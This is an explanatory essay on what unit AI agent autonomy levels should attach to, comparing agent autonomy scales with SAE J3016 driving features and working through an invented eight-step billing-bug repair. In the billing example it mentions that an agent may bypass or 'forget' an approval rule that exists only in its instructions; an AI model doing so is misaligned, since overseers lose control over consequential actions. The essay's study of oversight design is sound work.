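# Choosing the unit of autonomy classification for general-purpose AI agents

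## What an autonomy level describes and what it can be attached to

An autonomy level is a short label for how work is divided between a person and a machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such labels to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It also cites the driving standard SAE J3016 as evidence that an autonomy scale can serve as a basis for regulation. Researchers and companies now assign levels to AI agents too, but it is not obvious what a level should apply to when the same agent fixes software and answers customers.

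### The parts of a general-purpose agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of what an agent is, which is awkward for anyone who wants to grade independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This definition leaves open how independent an agent is.

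An agent is general-purpose if it carries out many different kinds of tasks on request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 such products and excludes agents for a single field, such as legal analysis. It includes Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because an agent that can write and run code can do much besides programming.

Such an agent has five parts that bear on autonomy. The model is the language model that reads the request and works out what to do next. The instructions are the text that sets the agent's role and limits, including standing orders from the developer or operator and the user's request. Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Without them, the model can only respond with text, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. Permissions determine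 which files, accounts and systems the tools may reach, and which uses need a person's consent first. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a laptop, a company's code or a live database. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds memory and activity logs to the list.

Another piece of software, the harness, runs the loop that connects these parts. If asked to fix some failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last result instead of following a sequence written in advance, so two similar requests may lead the same agent through quite different steps.

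### What a level records

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be a person or another agent. Their scale names the role that the design leaves to that user:

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves what it suggests.
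- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together, and the user can edit or take over the agent's share at any point.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work but seeks the user's expertise and preferences along the way, and the user can request changes without taking direct control.
- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, such as a missing password, or needs a yes for a consequential action.
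- **L5, observer:** the agent plans and does everything, while the user can watch the activity log and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

L3 and L4 are the easiest levels to confuse, since at both the agent sometimes stops to ask the user something. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a research report. An L3 agent may ask the user what the report should achieve, while an L4 agent has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation.

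They use the same example to make their main argument, sketching the agent at all five levels while holding the model, tools, environment and request constant. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search queries; at L5, the user gets a finished report with data analysis and figures. Only the interaction design differs, so a list of an agent's components is not enough to determine its level.

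Other work has also used these levels, making them the closest thing the field has to a common scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels unchanged, Staufer and colleagues applied them to the products in their index, and IMDA draws on them for its own four degrees of human involvement. However, IMDA defines autonomy slightly more broadly, to include how much the instructions leave to the agent's judgment. An agent given a detailed written procedure therefore has less autonomy than one given only a goal, even if neither ever stops to ask. The five roles do not directly capture this difference.

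An agent's autonomy in use can also differ from its designed level. Anthropic treats autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" but as something that depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%, although the product offered both groups the same choices. Feng and colleagues worry about a related case, in which the user approves everything without looking. The design makes this user an approver, but in practice they are close to an observer. The worked case below uses designed levels.

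### Autonomy apart from capability, permission and risk

Capability is what an agent is able to do. A highly capable agent can still be classified at L1 or L2 if its developers require it to consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, compares the capable agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. The paper uses the terms "autonomous capability levels" and "allowed autonomy levels", and only the second is close to autonomy in the sense used here.

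There is also some evidence from practice that an agent's autonomy doesn't depend on capability alone. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. If capability alone drove it, one would expect a jump with each new model. Running time is a rough proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a better model may also finish the same work sooner.

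An agent's permissions determine which systems it can access and what it can change in them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the agent's "action space" and distinguishes it from autonomy, which is how independently the agent acts within that space. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Its action space is small, but it has a great deal of autonomy. An agent that has a browser and a terminal but asks before each step has a large action space and little autonomy.

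At least one product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has separate controls for permission and autonomy. Its documentation page *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that commands can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user who combines the read-only sandbox with the policy "never" gets an agent that never stops to ask and cannot edit files. Product terms don't always follow this distinction. In Claude Code, a "permission mode" mostly determines which actions need the user's consent, so it sets autonomy as much as permission.

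Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The gap between these two groups is wide, although the scores are good only for comparing actions with one another, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

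Adding an approval step does not always reduce risk much. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test in which an L5 agent earns revenue on its own and an L4 agent fails to. If one click from its user would let the L4 agent succeed, it is about as dangerous as the L5 agent, even though its test result looks safer. IMDA treats autonomy as only one of several factors that make harm more likely, alongside the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. It judges severity by other factors, such as access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the action.

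### A billing bug in eight steps

The following example and its autonomy levels are invented. A software company has charged some customers the wrong amount, and an engineer asks one general-purpose agent to fix the bug and deal with its consequences. The work takes eight steps, and in one of them the agent gives part of the job to two subagents, which are agents it starts itself. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes a subagent as working in its own context, with its own tools and permissions, and returning a summary when it finishes.

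| Step | What the agent does | What the engineer can do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the fix | Drafts a plan and asks about priorities | Answer, and request changes | L3 |
| 2. Read the code | Opens the files it selects | Stop the run | L5 |
| 3. Search documentation | Looks up how the payment software works | Stop the run | L5 |
| 4. Edit the code | Starts two subagents, which make the changes | Stop the run | L5 |
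| 5. Run tests | Checks the new code, and repeats if it fails | Stop the run | L5 |
| 6. Migrate the production database | Suggests commands that alter the live customer records | Decide, and run the commands personally | L1 |
| 7. Deploy | Prepares the release and waits | Approve or refuse | L4 |
| 8. Email 200 customers | Writes and sends the messages | Stop the run | L5 |

At L5 the engineer can watch the log but can intervene only by stopping the run. In step 8 that may not help much. If the engineer notices a wrong figure after 120 emails have gone out, stopping the run spares only the remaining 80 customers.

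The arrangement is plausible but unwise. A careful company would probably want a person to approve the emails before they are sent, since IMDA uses a message to an outside party as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. Editing code has the same autonomy level but much lower stakes. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before changing it so that the user can restore it, though Anthropic warns that these checkpoints don't cover databases or deployments.

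The L1 at step 6 does not explain why the engineer runs the commands. The model may be able to write and execute the migration, but the company may have withheld the database password, or the agent may have the password and an instruction not to use it. Both safeguards result in the same level, but the second is weaker. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

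Suppose a customer, an auditor or the engineer's manager asks how autonomous this agent is. "L5" describes most of the work, since five of the eight steps are at that level, but it hides the one step that the company trusted least to the agent. "L1" is correct only for that step. A range from L1 to L5 is accurate but almost uninformative, because it covers the whole scale. Real products raise the same difficulty. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent inside its chat product, at L2 to L4, and note that a single product can offer ordinary chat at L1 and a "deep research" function at L3 to L5.

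What, then, is "the" level here, and of what? SAE J3016 can attach its levels to driving features, which a manufacturer designs in advance, but the billing agent has no ready-made features of that kind. There are six candidates for the unit:

- **The task** is a piece of work with a goal and a criterion of completion, which could be the whole repair or the migration alone.
- **The workflow stage** is one phase of the work, such as gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting.
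- **The tool or action** is a means such as the email sender, or one particular use of it.
- **The session** is the engineer's whole continuous run with the agent, from the first request to the last email.
- **The deployment** is the agent as this company has configured it, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions, in this environment.
- **The group of agents** is the main agent and its two subagents taken together.

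## The driving feature: the unit in SAE J3016

Well before anyone graded AI agents, engineers had to decide what a driving level applies to, because a car may drive itself through a traffic jam and need a person at the wheel a minute later. They did so in J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), defines six levels, each of which divides the "dynamic driving task" between a person and a machine. This task covers everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes decisions about when to travel and where to go.

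The levels also depend on who provides the fallback, which means dealing with a failure or conditions the system can't handle. Whoever provides it either resumes driving or brings the car to a stable stop.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
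| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The SAE level numbers don't correspond to the L1 to L5 that Feng and colleagues use for AI agents. At SAE Level 3, the person doesn't need to act unless the car prompts them to step in or something on it visibly breaks. This role is closer to the approver (L4) in Feng and colleagues' scale than to the consultant (L3).

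### What counts as a feature

Clause 3.7 of SAE J3016 defines a feature as a specific piece of functionality that a system has by design, "at a given level of driving automation within a particular ODD". The system is the hardware and software, and a feature is one of the things it does. The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the feature to work in. These can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and location. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All of these conditions together make up a single ODD, and the feature works as designed only when they all hold.

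Features vary in how much driving they do. Some perform a single manoeuvre, such as parallel parking or overtaking on a highway. A traffic jam feature drives for part of a trip and returns control to the driver when the traffic clears, while the feature that runs a driverless taxi handles complete trips. But to count as driving automation, a function must keep working from one event on the road to the next and respond to each. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and conventional cruise control holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front, so both are level 0.

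At Levels 3 and 4, the feature has to monitor the limits of its ODD and prevent engagement outside them. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can rely on a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead. If they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions are suitable.

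The level alone doesn't indicate how difficult those conditions are. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 feature for open roads and bad weather is much more demanding. SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both the level and the ODD. Without the ODD, "Level 4" could mean a car that parks itself or a taxi service covering a city centre.

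SAE J3016 "classifies the driving automation level of features rather than of vehicles". SAE International advises against the phrase "autonomous vehicle", partly because it implies that the vehicle is automated, rather than the driving. It recommends "equipped" for a car that has a Level 3 feature and "operated" for a car that such a feature is currently driving.

### One car with four features

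Clause 8.4 gives the example of a car with four features: Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway driving assistance, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams, and Level 4 automated valet parking. The owner can also drive it at Level 0 with everything switched off.

Suppose the owner takes this car to a shopping centre. On local streets the owner does all the driving. On a main road, adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the owner steers. On the highway, the assistance feature handles both steering and speed, but the owner must still watch the road and correct any mistakes. When traffic slows to a crawl, the owner engages the traffic jam feature and can stop watching the road, but must resume driving promptly if the car signals. The car gives that signal when the jam clears. The owner drives to the car park, gets out, and sends the car to find a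 space.

The car has been at five levels in one trip, though its four features share much of the same hardware and software. It has a level at any given moment, but no single level overall, because from the user's standpoint the features engage "sequentially, rather than simultaneously." The owner's role changes with the level, from driver to standby in the jam and to dispatcher in the car park. At every change, the owner either switched something on or off or got an alert, so it should be fairly clear who is meant to be doing what.

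Only one kind of vehicle can have a level of its own. SAE International calls it an "ADS-dedicated vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system), meaning that its manufacturer designed it for driverless operation on every trip within its ODD. A corporate campus shuttle would be an example. Such a vehicle has no other way of operating in normal service, so the levels of the feature and the vehicle are "effectively the same". Staff may still drive it by hand around a depot before or after a repair.

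The owner of a car with a Level 5 feature and a steering wheel can turn the feature off and drive at Level 0. A feature's level, even Level 5, therefore applies to the whole vehicle only if the vehicle always operates in the same way. By analogy, a single level might be reasonable for an AI agent that did one kind of work under one fixed arrangement with its user, but a general-purpose agent does many kinds of work under different arrangements.

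### Three rules that rely on the unit

Clause 8.2 states that manufacturers assign levels and that nobody measures them. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The level expresses the design intent, meaning the roles that the manufacturer meant the feature and its user to have. If the person on standby for a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the person still has the standby role, despite not performing it. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is still Level 4. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 because it can't handle one road.

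This gives manufacturers a lot of discretion, which a marketing department could abuse, but the definitions limit it. The manufacturer chooses the roles, and the definitions then determine the level. For example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over the driving is Level 3, even if its manufacturer calls it Level 4. The level does not measure safety, and a feature that falls short of Level 4 may be perfectly safe at Level 3.

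Under Clause 8.3, levels are nominal and never fractional. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and nobody should describe a feature as Level 2.5 or 4.7. A Level 3 feature that can usually reach a safe stop by itself is still Level 3, because a person has to be ready for the occasions when it can't. Calling it a "partial" Level 4 feature would make it unclear whether that person has to be ready. Fractions also fail to describe the car with four features, whose average level is 2.5, because at every point in the trip the owner either has to watch the road or doesn't.

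"Nominal" may be slightly too strong, because the levels do have an order. Each step up gives the system more of the driving or removes a restriction on where it can drive. SAE International rejects the idea that this order reflects merit, technical sophistication or the sequence in which products will reach the market. Because the levels are ordered, it makes sense to speak of the highest level available in a car, even though an average level is meaningless.

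The last of these rules, in clause 8.4, is that a feature can have only one level. The standard's example is a feature for dense, slow freeway traffic. This feature can't be both Level 4 and Level 3, because either it can always bring the car to a safe stop by itself or it relies on the driver at least some of the time.

If a system needs supervision in fast traffic but not in slow traffic, the manufacturer has made two features, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3, even if the driver thinks of them as a single product. J3016 defines a feature as functionality *at a given level*, so each feature has one level by definition.

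The manufacturer creates the features when it decides on the functions, the ODD, the level and the instructions for proper use, all of which the standard leaves to it. An inspector therefore couldn't find the features by taking a car apart. This is somewhat circular, because levels classify features and a feature is partly defined by its level. The circularity does little harm in practice, because the manufacturer has to build the boundary between two features into the car. In the example of fast and slow traffic, the Level 3 feature would have to detect that traffic was speeding up and alert the driver in time.

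### The carmakers' alternative and the 2026 revision

Six carmakers proposed applying J3016's levels to a different unit, the set of all automated driving functions that a driver can engage simultaneously, regardless of which system provides them. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) reports on their project, which Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen carried out through the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) with sponsorship from the US road safety regulator. Tellis's slide presentation of the project, *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, adds that using this unit makes it unnecessary to define "feature", "application" or "system".

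The advantage of this approach is clearest when a driver combines functions. Lane centring alone is Level 1 because the driver still controls the speed, and adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1 because the driver still steers. With both on, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, which is Level 2. Tellis and colleagues point out that supervising may come less naturally to people than driving does, and that researchers have associated it with complacency. A list of the car's features, each correctly marked as Level 1, would not show that combining them leaves the driver with this supervisory role.

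An AI agent could have the same problem. Suppose one function drafts replies for a person to send, and another sends whatever a person has put in the drafts folder. Each function alone leaves some of the work to a person, but if both are on and the second doesn't check who wrote the drafts, the agent sends emails that nobody has read.

J3016 partly allows for such combinations. It applies levels to the "feature(s)" engaged, and its definition of Level 1 excludes systems that steer and control speed at the same time. But SAE International doesn't specify which level applies when the driver in its example uses Level 1 cruise control and Level 1 lane centring together.

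The CAMP researchers still relied on features. Their procedure for assigning a level is a series of questions about what "the feature" does, and answering them correctly requires the manufacturer's description of its proper use. They also agreed that levels don't apply to whole vehicles, since a car with driving automation often runs at Level 0. Their proposal works better as a correction for combinations of features than as a replacement for the feature as the unit.

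The latest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 and kept the feature as the unit. As in 2021, the levels apply to "the driving automation feature(s) that are engaged" at any given moment. The visible change is in the short description of each level:

- Level 2 was "Partial Driving Automation". It is now "Driver support for steering AND speed", followed by a reminder that the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed.
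- Level 3 was "Conditional Driving Automation". The new text describes automated driving under defined conditions, with a person needed to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction.
- Level 4 was "High Driving Automation". It now has almost the same description as Level 3, except that no human driving is needed to mitigate risk.

SAE International made this change to help people understand how the levels differ, and it warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions. It also added a note to the document's scope that J3016 is not a safety standard. The new wording looks like an improvement because it describes what the person has to do, whereas "partial", "high" and "full" describe amounts and encourage people to read the levels as a ranking.

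### Four tests for any unit

The driving feature has four properties that make it usable as a unit, and the same properties can serve as tests for any other candidate. They resemble some of the criteria that Tellis and colleagues set for the levels themselves. The CAMP researchers wanted levels that give every system a unique classification, that engineers can apply to a design proposal before development ends, and that are simple enough to mean something to a driver. Applied to the unit, and with a test for responsibility added, the requirements are:

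- **It can be identified in advance.** Someone can state where the unit begins and ends before anyone uses it, as a manufacturer does with a feature's functions and ODD.
- **One level holds throughout it.** The division of roles between the person and the machine does not change partway through.
- **Someone is responsible for assigning its level.** This party knows the design well enough to choose the level and has to tell users what it requires of them.
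- **There are few enough to use.** The people who rely on the levels can keep track of them all.

Driving passes these tests largely because there is only one driving task. Every feature performs some or all of the same short list of subtasks, so SAE International could define the levels as shares of that list. The manufacturer is the obvious party to assign the levels, since it designs the feature and writes the owner's manual. SAE International notes that a wide range of features could exist at each level, but the number is manageable within one car, where a driver only has to learn a handful. Driving does least well on the requirement for one level throughout, because a combination such as lane centring and cruise control needs separate treatment.

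The dynamic driving task also stays the same because J3016 excludes so much from it. The operator of a driverless taxi fleet may automate route planning and even the choice of destination, but both remain outside the task. A separate document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), covers coordination between vehicles.

A general-purpose agent has no obvious counterpart to the dynamic driving task. The billing repair involves reading code, migrating a database and emailing customers, which share no list of subtasks to divide between the engineer and the agent. J3016 also excludes decisions about what to do and in what order, and these are a large part of the agent's work.

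A ready-made unit that passes the tests is hard to find without a fixed task. The engineer's request, to fix the bug and deal with its consequences, doesn't specify where the work ends, and the model chooses many of the steps as it goes. The company could write something like an ODD for the agent, such as limiting it to one code repository and no live data. But then either the agent would have to detect when it was about to leave that domain, as a Level 3 driving feature must, or other software would have to stop it. The level changes from L3 to L5 to L1 and back up during the repair, without the engineer switching anything on or off.

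Responsibility is also more divided than it is for a car. The agent's developer supplies the model and the permission settings, the company decides which systems the agent can reach and sets its standing instructions, and the engineer may choose how much to approve in advance. Any of them can change the autonomy level, but none of them sees the whole design as a carmaker does. The number of units may also grow, because the next request might involve a kind of work the company has not yet classified.

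Some AI products have functions that resemble driving features. The closest is probably "deep research" in OpenAI's chat product, which the developer designed for one kind of work and the user deliberately turns on. But even this function has a range of levels, L3 to L5, in the index by Staufer and colleagues.

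## The units that existing AI agent frameworks use

Most frameworks for AI agents assign autonomy levels to "an agent" or "a system" without explaining where one agent ends and the next begins. Their examples are more informative because each has to be a particular thing. Depending on the framework, the example may be a whole product, a single request, a piece of program code or a way of using a chatbot.

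### What each framework classifies

Feng and colleagues define a level as a design decision that a developer makes about an agent. Their research-report example is narrower, covering a single request during which the user's role stays the same. In the L4 version, the user can specify before submitting the request which actions will need approval, so the user makes part of the design decision for each request. But a footnote applies the scale to a whole product, placing Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites, at L2.

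Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy through an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks with a person or another AI agent on standby. The agent gets no help in the first round, and it counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks. If it falls short, the standby user approves and rejects actions, as at L4, then gives feedback typical of L3, and so on until the agent passes. An agent would get a higher level on easier tasks or with a lower pass mark, so its level depends partly on the test. The method also partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. A better model could move an agent from L4 to L5 even if its developers hadn't changed when it consults the user.

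*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) rates AI systems on performance and generality but puts autonomy on a separate scale. Each level of that scale describes a way for a person and an AI to interact, with the AI acting as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. (In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user.) The paper's examples are activities, such as revising one's writing with a grammar checker or having a language model summarize documents, so one language model could appear at several levels depending on how someone uses it. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use.

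Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, focus on the program instead of the person. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* grades how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, which tools to run, and whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The billing agent writes and runs new code when it repairs the software, so it would probably be at the highest level throughout, even while it waits for the engineer to approve the release. The whole repair would then have one level, but that level wouldn't describe the engineer's role.

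In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) also examine code, without running the agent. They score the software around the model on the impact its actions could have and the oversight people have over it, and demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for agents. Feng and colleagues accept that inspecting code saves money and avoids the risks of running an agent, but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and user interact. In the billing repair, an inspector could find the approval gate that precedes the release, but the code might not show whether the agent would stop to ask about priorities at the start, because that may depend on the model.

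*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies whole systems, but gives each one a profile of four properties instead of a single level: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Two of its examples, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars, each do only one kind of work, so a single autonomy level suits them better than it would suit a general-purpose agent.

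Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. The levels are based on the user's control, the range of work the agent does, and its access to outside tools. An agent with a few narrow functions tends to get a low level, so Feng and colleagues' highly autonomous calculator agent would probably rank low.

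Interface would hold users mainly responsible at Levels 1 to 3 and shift liability toward developers at Levels 4 and 5. It models this on UK automated vehicle law, which protects the person in charge of a car from criminal liability, but only for damage the car causes in self-driving mode. Interface suggests that an agent's prompts or override features could similarly return responsibility to a user who can step in. So although the brief assigns levels to agents, its reasoning about liability depends on who had control when the harm occurred.

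In its 2026 guidance, Singapore's IMDA considers autonomy alongside factors that depend on how an organisation uses an agent, so two customers of the same product could give different answers about these factors. The TrustX framework, also from 2026, similarly deals with agents inside a company.

| Framework | Stated unit | Unit in practice | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent's design | One agent handling one request, or a whole product | The developer, possibly with certification by an outside body |
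| Morris and colleagues | A mode of interaction | An activity, such as summarizing documents | Whoever designs or chooses the interaction |
| Mitchell and colleagues | An AI agent | What the model controls in a program | Anyone who knows how the program works |
| Cihon and colleagues | An AI agent | The software around the model | An inspector |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | An AI system | A named system, such as AlphaGo | An outside assessor |
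| Interface | An AI agent | The user's control when harm occurs | Courts, insurers and regulators |
| IMDA | An agent | An organisation's use of an agent | The organisation |
| Staufer and colleagues | A product | A product, one mode of it, or its design and deployment separately | Outside researchers |

### How the AI Agent Index assigned levels

The index by Staufer and colleagues is the largest attempt to apply autonomy levels to real products. The researchers started with 95 candidate products and kept 30. To be included, a product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and either popular or from a major developer. It also had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change its environment, and reach at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

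Staufer and colleagues equate L2 with a level described by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, where a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. This description seems closer to L3 or L4, since an L2 agent shares the planning and the work with its user. Even experts in these scales may therefore find it hard to match levels between them.

Seven of the paper's authors, including Feng, filled in 45 fields of information for each product, including its autonomy level. Each author handled particular fields across all the products. This should have made the levels easier to compare, because the same person or people applied the scale to every product.

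The annotators used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and created accounts where they could, but they ran no experiments. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to look for errors. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields and resolved them through discussion. That figure is weak evidence about the reliability of the autonomy levels, because many of the other fields record simple facts such as the price or the place of incorporation. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

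Staufer and colleagues, unlike a carmaker assigning a level under SAE J3016, had to infer the design from what was visible, and sometimes they couldn't. The AI Agent Index rates Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, L4 to L5 because the annotators hadn't seen it ask for approval. It is L5 if it never asks and L4 if it asks in some situation they didn't see.

### Why chat, browser and enterprise agents got different levels

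The AI Agent Index divides the products it covers into 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Chat applications such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT generally got L1 to L3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. According to the index's *ChatGPT* entry, which gives a range of L1 to L2, the tasks are often narrow and the user has to plan anything more complex.

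Some products in the chat category are rated higher. The AI Agent Index rates ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4 because the user can take over the agent's work and hand it back (L2), the agent can ask for feedback (L3), and in some cases it continues if the user doesn't answer (L4). Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4. Its plan mode is most like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, Claude Code can take many steps without asking.

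The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry describes a similar change in OpenAI's coding agent. At first, Codex can only read files and needs approval for every edit or command. Once the user marks a folder as trusted, Codex can edit files there and asks for approval only to go outside the workspace or run something outside the sandbox. The annotators gave it L1 to L3, although an agent that interrupts the user only for permission sounds like L4. It isn't obvious why Claude Code reaches L4 and Codex doesn't.

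Browser agents got L4 to L5 because they tend to work through a request without stopping. Users of Comet and an agent called Browser Use can't easily steer the work between sending a request and getting the result. But some agents that use a browser ask for approval before high-risk steps such as logging in or making a payment. The categories are also somewhat loose, since the paper uses Browser Use as one of its two examples of highly autonomous browser agents, while the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product.

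Enterprise platforms needed two ranges because their customers use them to build agents. During design, the customer chooses the agent's triggers, permitted actions and limits. Eight of the 13 platforms provide AI help with this work, typically at L1 or L2. The finished agent often operates at L3 to L5, and an event such as a new email can start it without a user's request.

The two ranges describe different systems, not one agent that gains autonomy when the company deploys it. The design-phase level describes an assistant that helps someone build an agent, and the post-deployment level describes the agent that person built. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry makes this fairly clear. The design assistant asks plenty of questions before it starts (L1 to L3), while the finished agents run in the background and contact the user only about obstacles or ambiguities (L3 to L4). Classifying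 the two separately would remove much of the apparent spread in this category.

Deployment can also make it unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but nobody makes one when an incoming email triggers the agent. The user could be the employee who built the agent, the colleague who receives its output or the customer who sent the email, and each may have a different role.

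For platforms, the annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can build agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate these agents at L5, though a cautious customer may not have built any.

### Whether the ranges count against the product as a unit

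Staufer and colleagues note that most of the agents in the index operate across a range of autonomy levels. A single level for each product, such as L5 for Comet and L1 for ChatGPT, would not capture that range. Whether this makes the product the wrong unit depends on what produces each range.

| Product | Level in the index | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | L1–L2 | Tasks differ in how much the user has to plan |
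| Codex | L1–L3 | The user can mark a folder as trusted |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | The user can choose between modes |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | The user has several kinds of control in the same mode |
| Comet | L4–L5 | The annotators were unsure |
| Breeze Agents | L1–L3 in design, L5 deployed | The design assistant and the finished agent have separate levels |

Comet's range is not evidence against using the product as the unit, because Perplexity presumably knows whether its agent ever asks for approval and could settle the question. The ranges for Codex and Claude Code are evidence against it, because the user's role changes with the settings, much as a driver's role changes when switching from cruise control to a traffic jam feature. For these two products, the mode would be a better unit, although a single mode may still cover more than one level.

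A single mode, such as ChatGPT Agent, can also span a range of autonomy levels. This may be partly because the scale combines what the user can do with what the agent asks the user to do. An agent that lets the user take over at any time but rarely asks for anything fits parts of both L2 and L4. To fix this, the scale would need a rule for which consideration takes priority, since dividing the product into smaller units wouldn't help.

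The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry puts the agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio at L2 to L4, partly because users can continue the work themselves inside Microsoft's applications. However, the paper also lists Copilot Studio among platforms whose deployed agents often operate at L3 to L5. Customers can build many different agents on this platform, so either range could be reasonable, depending on which agents the annotator had in mind.

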